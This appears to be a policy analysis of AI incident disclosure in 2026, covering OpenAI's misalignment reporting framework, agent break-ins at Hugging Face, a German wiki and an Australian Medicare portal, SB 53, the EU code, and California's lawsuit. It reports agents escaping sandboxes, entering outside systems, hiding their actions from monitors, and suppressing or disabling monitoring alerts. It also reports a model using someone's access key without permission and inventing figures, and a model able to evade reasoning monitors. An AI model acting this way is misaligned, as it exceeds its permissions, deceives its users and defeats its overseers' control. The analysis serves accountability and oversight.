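OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. The framework uses "misalignment" broadly, for behaviour that doesn't fit a model's goals, instructions or safety limits. It therefore covers far more than break-ins, including cases where a model hides a mistake from its user.

Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs more investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI therefore makes the decision about publication itself. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*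 describes three tracks:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, especially if it involves third parties | No fixed date; a first notice "as soon as possible" |

OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The firm targets thus apply mainly to cases that stayed inside the company, leaving none for cases that affected outsiders. OpenAI has a security reason for this, since publicly naming a victim before it has fixed the flaw could invite more attacks, but a deadline for telling the victim privately would carry much less risk. Kwon told the Australian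 inquiry that OpenAI had introduced immediate notification of affected parties, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

OpenAI published six reports of past cases along with the framework, but none covered the Medicare breach, which the company had known about for at least five weeks. The likely explanation, according to Tom's Hardware, is that all six came from the faster tracks, while a case involving a government website would go on the slow one. OpenAI's silence that day was defensible because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before, and the tabled messages show that government staff were worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before they were ready. However, OpenAI could still have published a notice that left out the country and the agency.

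OpenAI had discovered at least three of the six cases on 25 May, 114 days before it published them, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. In one, a model looking for a county's earnings figures used someone's access key without permission. When it still couldn't find the numbers, it made some up and presented them as genuine. OpenAI missed no target, because the framework didn't exist yet. OpenAI now says it will publish cases even before it has fully corrected the behaviour, so later reports should appear sooner.

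Six cases are still a lot of bad news for a company to release voluntarily at once, and OpenAI has promised to keep publishing such reports regularly. What share of all incidents the six represent is less clear. OpenAI warns that the reports don't show how often its models misbehave. California's attorney general, who has sued the company over the Hugging Face breach, refers to 80 known incidents (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The figures aren't directly comparable, because a single incident can affect several organisations and the attorney general may define "incident" differently. But outsiders can't check how OpenAI chose the six without a list of the cases it investigated and decided not to publish.

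### What the law would have required

The next table applies three sets of rules to the three incidents. The California and EU answers are judgements, since no court has ruled on how those rules apply to the incidents.

| Incident | Does SB 53's definition cover it? | Do the EU Code's deadlines apply? | Does Australian law require notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possibly, as deception of the developer | Arguably, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Not relevant |
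| German wiki | Probably not | Uncertain; at most 15 days if it counts as a serious incident | Not relevant |
| Medicare portal | Almost certainly not | Probably not, without an effect on the EU market | Probably not |

Nobody was hurt in any of these cases, so SB 53 could realistically apply only through its clause on models that deceive their developers, which also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents in the Hugging Face case evaded OpenAI's controls and, according to The Korea Times, tried to hide what they had done. The law exempts tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. A regulator could also point out that OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" about losing control of AI. If the law did apply, the report would have been due around 4 August. OpenAI had disclosed the breach publicly two weeks earlier, so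 a report might have given the state more details but would not have informed it any sooner.

The wiki agents also tried to hide their behaviour from human monitors, but it would be hard to argue that swapping test answers on an abandoned website materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. The Medicare breach closely resembles the hypothetical hospital break-in that SB 53 would probably miss.

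In the EU, the main dispute is whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official argues that it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official's argument looks stronger for Hugging Face than for the other two incidents, because one of the two models involved in that incident was already public. The takeover of a German website affected someone in the EU, but the harm may have been too small to qualify. The Medicare breach seems to have had no effect in Europe.

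The Commission also gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes. It could not have fined OpenAI in June or July for reporting late. Those powers were in force by the time OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach.

Australia had no reporting duty specifically for AI incidents, and its government is only now considering one for incidents involving cybersecurity. The country's general data-breach scheme protects personal information, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed any. The government is also examining whether the agent's access broke Australian law.

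SB 53 and the EU's code require companies to report incidents to a regulator, but not to the victim. If either had applied to the Medicare breach, officials in California or Brussels could have known about a vulnerability in an Australian government server while the people running it did not. Australia could close this gap by requiring companies to warn the victim as well, and by specifying where to send the warning. OpenAI's email went unread for a day and a half because it was sent to a general inbox, a delay that a designated contact would have prevented.

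### Was there really no standard?

OpenAI argued in September that nobody had agreed how to report such events. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question, to be covered in publications such as system cards. It considered the Hugging Face breach a security incident, so it followed the usual security procedure and disclosed its role within a day. It considered the wiki another example of behaviour its research had already documented.

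Yet OpenAI had already accepted one relevant standard, the EU's code of practice, which includes deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. It announced in July 2025 that it intended to sign the code (OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*), and then did so. OpenAI can reasonably reply that the code covers reports to a regulator about serious harm, not what to tell the public about a model that misbehaves without hurting anyone. That reply is persuasive for most of the six cases published on 16 September, such as a model hiding its mistakes in a summary.

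This argument is less persuasive for the wiki incident. OpenAI evidently thought the episode might be reportable, since it sent the Commission an incident report. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's owner who has taken over the site.

The defence is very weak for the Medicare breach. The EU's code probably didn't apply, but OpenAI's security team handled the case and described it to Services Australia as a security vulnerability. Telling an organisation about a vulnerability in its system is ordinary practice in computer security, and OpenAI knew how to do it. In early July it found that its agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software. It had notified JFrog by 8 July, within days of the outage that exposed the problem, but it took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia.

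### Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot

The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened. Meta's incident was the breach that followed a contractor's error in setting up a cybersecurity test.

Anthropic's case shows why it helps to separate the delay in detecting an incident from the delay in reporting it. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be isolated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic announced the findings within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that Anthropic would have told the government about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". That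 fits how quickly it went public after finding the three cases. But it had not noticed them when they happened, and a company's willingness to report promptly doesn't help the victims of a break-in it hasn't detected.

The review also shows an advantage of public disclosure over confidential reporting. Anthropic seems to have searched its records because of the breach at Hugging Face, which was public knowledge. If OpenAI had reported the breach only to California's Office of Emergency Services, the office would have had to keep the report confidential, and Anthropic might not have known to look.

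## Whether legal duties have changed what companies disclose

OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems during the first year of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law probably didn't cover most of those break-ins, so any effect it had on disclosure is easier to find in what OpenAI published about its policies and new models.

### OpenAI's documents before and after SB 53

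OpenAI already had a voluntary safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and usually issued a system card with a new model. In May 2026 it added a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company designates this policy as its safety framework under SB 53 and as the public summary that the EU's code of practice calls for.

| | Before SB 53 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI chose to follow | The same, plus the Frontier Governance Framework, which SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow |
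| Changes to the framework | OpenAI decided what to announce | OpenAI must publish and explain material changes within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | Usually a system card, but none for GPT-4.1 | System cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra; the law sets release day as the deadline |
| Incidents | No regular public reports | Confidential reports to the state if an incident meets SB 53's definition; voluntary public reports since September |

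The new framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections; and loss of control. SB 53 doesn't treat political manipulation as a catastrophic risk, so that category almost certainly comes from the EU's code. The definition of loss of control follows SB 53, including its reference to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

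The two sets of rules therefore changed what OpenAI wrote down about its procedures. It is harder to show that the public learned more about any particular model because of SB 53, since OpenAI was already publishing system cards for most of its models. The biggest increase in disclosure in 2026 was in reports of misbehaving agents, which OpenAI began to publish after a series of embarrassing discoveries. SB 53 mostly doesn't require these reports.

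### The missing risk tiers

In the new framework, OpenAI sorts models into tiers from 1 to 3 according to how dangerous their abilities are. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, a model reaches tier 2 if it meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat, and tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times by leaving these tiers out. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The cards also had no sections for the four categories. If a court found one violation for each release, the penalties could reach $3 million.

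OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It pointed out that it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. It had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results could not cover that risk.

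The allegation looks too broad in some respects. OpenAI sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation, which it calls an exploratory area. It says it estimates risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable". It promises to document its results in a model report and to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. OpenAI states in the framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. That statement looks false if OpenAI made no estimate for Astra, and if it did make one, SB 53 required it to publish a summary. OpenAI could reply that it published relevant findings when it admitted that Astra could evade the monitors that read the model's reasoning. It could add that it describes most of its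 loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

That admission also shows why a reader would want to know the tier. Models in tier 2 for loss of control can reliably evade several kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. In tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that a model is evading human control. Someone who read OpenAI's findings might suspect that Astra had reached tier 2, but could not learn whether OpenAI agreed.

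### Broken promises and weak ones

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules and only requires them to follow those rules. This makes a specific promise legally riskier than a vague one. For example, one company might promise to run three named tests for loss of control on every model and to delay any release that fails, while another promises to assess the risk "as appropriate". If both skip the tests, the first has clearly broken the law, but the second can argue that testing wasn't appropriate this time. The first company's lawyers would probably suggest vaguer wording the next year.

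An earlier dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with a high cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI put in that category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had launched it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the wording was clear.

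In May, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework, under which a breach would be harder to show than under the February wording. OpenAI doesn't tie a particular safeguard to any tier in the framework. It promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it "may" seek input from outside experts. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to reduce its legal exposure, because the EU's code also called for a public document.

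Companies that publish vague frameworks still face some legal constraints. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, so a false claim in the Preparedness Framework could lead to a penalty. The EU's AI Office can also ask for details that the public version leaves out. California could go further by requiring each framework to name the tests, the results that would cause concern, and how the company would respond. Ziosi and colleagues list how detailed these frameworks must be among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

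Neither of the Midas Project's allegations has led to a publicly announced penalty. In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

### What California accuses OpenAI of

When California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older, more general laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs, where Attorney General Rob Bonta sets out the case, mention SB 53.

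In the first claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is for public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

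SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, and California courts let plaintiffs base such claims on breaches of other laws. Much of what Bonta alleges would also fall under SB 53. He says OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and gave misleading assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, known as sandboxes. OpenAI makes a similar assurance in its Frontier Governance Framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing connections] by default." Its agents got out of their sandbox two months after it published that sentence.

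One reason not to rely on SB 53 alone is that OpenAI's framework covers models it has deployed externally but covers those it uses internally only "in some cases". Yet an unreleased research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI pointed to this gap in August, when it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break into someone else's system, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

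The older laws also offer stronger remedies. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine, but under the older laws Bonta is also asking a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The fines he requests are smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, the total could be far higher.

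Other states are using consumer-protection law in a similar way. A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (4 August 2026) that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it misrepresented ChatGPT. Florida later asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted the injunction, a lawsuit partly about misleading statements would produce a form of oversight that California's legislature left out of SB 53.

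### How Bonta uses OpenAI's own words

Bonta draws much of his case from what OpenAI has published. He argues that the company could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face because it has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He also cites its October report that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and research it published a month later suggesting that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

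The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To win on this point, he must show that the assurances were untrue, and much of his evidence comes from OpenAI's own account of what went wrong.

### More than 80 incidents

The complaint's most quoted claim is that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta has also described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 "known incidents", and his office called it "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because an agent that reaches the internet against instructions and reads a public web page has escaped its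 developer's control but hasn't necessarily attacked anyone.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knows of roughly a third of the total. That would be strong evidence that voluntary reporting omits most cases, though not necessarily the most serious ones.

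The comparison is hard to check without a list of the 80. OpenAI's public reports about misalignment also include cases where a model hid a mistake or invented figures, which may not count as losing control of an agent. Several of the 80 could come from one faulty test run, and some of the undisclosed cases may still be under investigation. OpenAI may also have told an affected organisation about an incident without telling the public. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) confirms only that the figure is higher than both what OpenAI has disclosed and what outside researchers have found.

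Even so, the state's investigation has already produced a rough total for one kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI's voluntary reports did not provide. Two months earlier, in September, the company had warned that its published cases didn't show how often its models misbehaved.

### The dispute over the subpoenas

Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. In the complaint, he says OpenAI responded with only a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and several dozen redacted messages to outsiders, which described only selected security incidents and only in general terms. He says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

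This is his main reason for calling the answers inadequate. An investigator who sees only the incidents a company selects can't tell how often its safeguards fail or whether those incidents are typical. Redactions may also hide which safeguard failed. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the attorney general's office says the full scale of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions".

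OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to be careful. A message to a victim can describe a flaw the victim hasn't fixed, and lawyers' advice about an incident is usually privileged. The state also sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, while OpenAI was still reviewing past model activity. But OpenAI could still have given the state a confidential list with a date and a short description for each incident. If Bonta's account is accurate, even a legal demand for information doesn't guarantee a full answer.

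A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to obtain information, including sworn testimony and court-ordered access to documents. These could help resolve a disagreement about the Hugging Face attack. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, its own security alert led staff to the connection. Internal messages from those days should show which version is right.

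OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

OpenAI isn't the only company with this problem. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their models, and TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September he was examining Anthropic as well. The other companies' break-ins somewhat weaken the claim that OpenAI's culture was unusually reckless, but they do little to answer the claim that OpenAI described its testing as safer than it was. Most of the steps Pusateri listed came after the attack, so they are more relevant to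 what a court should order now than to whether OpenAI misled anyone before July.

### The FTC and Anthropic's investors

The federal government is also using general consumer-protection law to seek information about AI safety. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

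The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order that the company must follow for years, with penalties for breaking it. In past privacy cases, such orders have required regular assessments by outsiders. An investigation of an AI company's promises could also lead to compulsory checks that no AI law provides for. The FTC has accused neither company of wrongdoing.

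Securities law, by contrast, protects investors. A company that sells shares to the public must describe the risks that could matter to buyers. If its filing contains a false or misleading statement about something important, investors can sue, often without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Customers, governments and critics can read such filings too, and they learned from one on 10 November that Anthropic had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research.

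Securities disclosure is seriously limited as a substitute for a safety law, though, because it covers risks to a company's value, which can differ greatly from risks to the public. A small chance of contributing to an epidemic might matter less to an investor than a large chance of losing a major customer. Companies also have a legal reason to list every conceivable danger in a filing, so investors can find it hard to tell a likely problem from a remote one.

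### Results still to come

The European Commission has begun to use its new investigative powers under the AI Act, according to Mondaq, but no fines under them are publicly known. The Commission received OpenAI's reports on Hugging Face and the German wiki, so its rules have probably given officials some information, though the public can't yet tell how much.

Outsiders also don't know how many incident reports companies filed in California in the first year, or whether any concerned an incident that never reached the press, because the state's first anonymised summaries aren't due until 2027. A low total could mean that little went wrong or that SB 53's definition excluded most of what did. The California figure of more than 80 will offer a rough comparison. If OpenAI lost control of its agents that often and the state received only one or two reports from all developers, lawmakers would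 have good reason to widen the definition.

### Whether lawsuits discourage candour

California's suit gives AI companies a reason to publish less. If a company releases an awkward incident report, a state may now quote it in court. OpenAI gave the attorney general a figure for its losses of control, and the figure then appeared in a headline.

However, a frank report is less dangerous to a company than a false reassurance. Bonta's deception claim depends on what OpenAI said about its safeguards before they failed. If OpenAI had written before the attack that it didn't run its usual monitors on some hacking tests, he would have found it much harder to argue that the company misled the public about its monitoring. Silence wouldn't have protected OpenAI completely either, because the nuisance claim concerns how it tested its models, and the state can demand records of incidents it never published.

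There is little sign so far that investigations have stopped OpenAI from publishing. The attorneys general wrote to the company on 4 August, and its technical report on Hugging Face came out three weeks later. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. That month OpenAI introduced its reporting framework and disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Journalists and researchers were putting heavy pressure on the company at the time, so it might have published more without the legal threat. The suit is less than three weeks old, so it is too early to see its effect.

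The greater danger may be that companies stop looking for problems. Reuters' sources said that legal advisers were among those at OpenAI who resisted a wider inquiry into the German wiki. OpenAI denied this. If the sources were right, fear of liability was already discouraging investigation before any state had sued over the agents. California's case partly counters this incentive by treating poor monitoring as a wrong in itself, so a company that stopped searching its records could face the same accusation.

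Lawmakers could further reduce the legal risk of disclosing incidents without excusing the harm. California's rules of evidence already prevent a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to fix things, but this doesn't clearly protect a published account of what went wrong. The state could extend similar protection to prompt, accurate incident reports. Prosecutors could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses, and a company that hid or misdescribed an incident would lose the protection. American pilots get comparable protection when they report their own mistakes to NASA.

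## Whether companies that publish also support binding rules

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), lists SB 53 among the laws the company has supported. A year earlier, while legislators were still working on the bill, he had asked Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy California's requirements by joining other schemes.

The best evidence of whether companies that publish a lot also accept binding rules is what they did while legislators could still change or reject a specific bill. General calls for regulation are weaker evidence because they commit a company to nothing. Praise for a law after the governor has signed it is also weaker evidence because it can't affect whether the law passes.

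### The record on named bills

SB 1047 was the hardest test because it went well beyond disclosure. OpenAI opposed it. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters, and The Markup (2024) counts all three among the bill's opponents. However, a Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after legislators amended it, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" because the precise tests might have gone out of date quickly. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, publicly backed the bill (Fortune, 2024).

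Anthropic was the only frontier developer that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named among SB 53's supporters. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* lists Meta and OpenAI among the largest and most vocal opponents, but IAPP found no public opposition from either. Both accounts could be roughly right, since a company can press officials without criticising a bill in public, and OpenAI's letter to Newsom never mentioned SB 53 by name. After the signing, OpenAI said it was "pleased" and Meta called the law "a positive step", according to Tech Policy Press.

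Much of the open opposition came from trade groups. Gizmodo reported that two groups that opposed SB 53 count Amazon, Google and Meta among their members. But a group's position is weak evidence of any one member's position. In 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic ended up on the other side.

New York legislators passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, an industry group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against this and other New York bills. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent company,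 Alphabet, focused their New York lobbying spending on bills like RAISE. The super PAC Leading the Future planned to target RAISE's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his campaign for Congress.

Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill's text with wording almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law she signed. They were welcoming a second state's adoption of California's approach, so their support is poor evidence of what they thought of the stricter bill. Bores told Transformer that some leading AI companies had commented seriously on early drafts. He blamed the most expensive opposition on California venture capital groups that had declined to suggest detailed edits.

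The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing adds fewer obligations than it seems to, because the AI Act binds these companies whether or not they sign.

| | What it publishes | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
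| Anthropic | System cards, safety framework, long risk reports | Cautious support after changes | Endorsed before the final vote | Supported the signed version | Signed | Only if the federal law is at least as strong as its own plan |
| OpenAI | System cards, two safety frameworks, misalignment reports | Opposed | Sought another way to comply; asked for a stronger law in 2026 | Supported the signed version | Signed | Yes, once a federal framework is in place |
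| Google | Model cards, sometimes late, and a safety framework | Opposed | Its trade groups opposed | Lobbied | Signed | No explicit position |
| Meta | Less than it used to | Opposed | Reported opponent; praised it after signing | Lobbied | Refused | No clear position |
| Microsoft | Safety framework | Critical letter; said it was neutral | No clear position | No clear position | Signed | Prefers a national law |
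| xAI | Very little | Musk backed it | No clear position | No clear position | One chapter | No clear position; sued over Colorado's AI law |

How much a company publishes is a poor guide to whether it will support a bill, though these six companies are too few to establish a reliable pattern. Anthropic publishes a lot and has the best record of supporting bills. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and its publications through the end of that year earned it the highest score of any company for keeping the 2023 White House commitments. Musk supported the bill, even though xAI has since scored near the bottom for transparency.

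A company's general proposals are an even worse guide to whether it will support a specific bill. In 2023, Microsoft argued for a regulator that would license advanced models, which the comparison by Pielemeier and colleagues shows is stricter than anything in SB 53. It then wrote to lawmakers criticizing SB 1047.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI objected to California's SB 1047 in a letter, *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (21 August 2024). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons, because states lack the expertise and would compete with it for scarce staff. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He cited the voluntary White House commitments as part of the federal effort already under way, so OpenAI was using its own promises as an argument against a state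 law. The federal bills he said OpenAI had endorsed would have supported a testing institute, research access and AI education, but would not have set safety rules for developers.

In March 2025 OpenAI made the clearest proposal by a company to replace binding rules with voluntary cooperation. Companies that voluntarily let a federal institute review their models would be protected from liability and from state rules on frontier model security, according to Insurance Journal (2025). OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that part of the incentive should be not having "to go through the state stuff".

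In the letter to Newsom that August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The first option was fairly reasonable, since the code is backed by a regulator that can investigate and fine companies. The second would have left the law with little force, because such agreements are voluntary. The final SB 53 includes a much narrower form of the idea, letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet certain conditions.

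By the spring of 2026 OpenAI had turned to the states for legislation. Under a plan Lehane called "reverse federalism", states would pass similar laws first, and Congress would then adopt them nationally. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes the plan as a fallback after the industry failed to get the federal law it wanted, with OpenAI lobbying for safety laws that the industry could accept. Nathan Calvin of Encode was pleasantly surprised that OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, which included mandatory audits.

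OpenAI formalised the plan in its June 2026 blueprint. Congress would build on the provisions common to the California, New York and Illinois laws, add mandatory federal testing, and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. States would keep control of areas such as child protection and electricity. OpenAI had previously wanted relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation, but now it wanted a binding federal law in place first.

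However, the blueprint had a large gap. OpenAI proposed reports of critical incidents "involving deployed models", which would have left out the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face a month later. In July, while the breach was still undisclosed, Lehane (2026) named three essentials for state laws in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that adding much more risked "policy creep".

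Five weeks later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request came exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls OpenAI the first major lab to seek changes to the law, though Anthropic had listed improvements it wanted when it endorsed the bill. OpenAI made its request about ten days before the legislative session ended, which left little time to pass anything. Its conduct when legislators return to the subject will be better evidence of whether it supports binding rules.

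On 9 September Lehane endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, children's use of chatbots and screening of synthetic DNA orders. He acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't previously endorsed some of them, and said recent jumps in capability had changed the company's view. All four had already passed the legislature, so the endorsements could influence only the governor. But Lehane also wrote that any voluntary industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory rules, nearly the opposite of what he had proposed in March 2025.

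### Anthropic's support and its conditions

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote. Anthropic (2025) said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The company also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, neither of which the final law fully provides. The endorsement hurt Anthropic somewhat politically, since most of the industry's lobbying groups opposed the bill, but the duties would have been only a small burden on the company.

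Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer a federal standard, but they differ on what should happen before one exists and on how strong it must be. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws because, Amodei said that October, it would have blocked the states "without offering a federal alternative". In June 2026 Anthropic said Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only on the safety functions it covers. That framework includes government power to block or deter dangerous releases, whereas OpenAI's blueprint leaves release decisions to the developer. A federal law could therefore meet all of OpenAI's requests without meeting Anthropic's condition.

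In Europe, Anthropic has joined Google DeepMind in arguing for industry-led standards. Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, reports that both companies think fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cybersecurity risks without a competitive "race to the bottom". This is compatible with Anthropic's position in the United States, because the EU already has a binding law and someone has to work out the technical details. Companies that write those details could also make the law easier to satisfy. That risk depends largely on whether the AI Office can reject an industry standard it considers too weak, and whether the companies would support its right to do so.

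### Federal preemption

A company can sincerely want a national law and still use it to override stricter state laws, so the preemption terms it proposes deserve as much attention as its support for federal rules.

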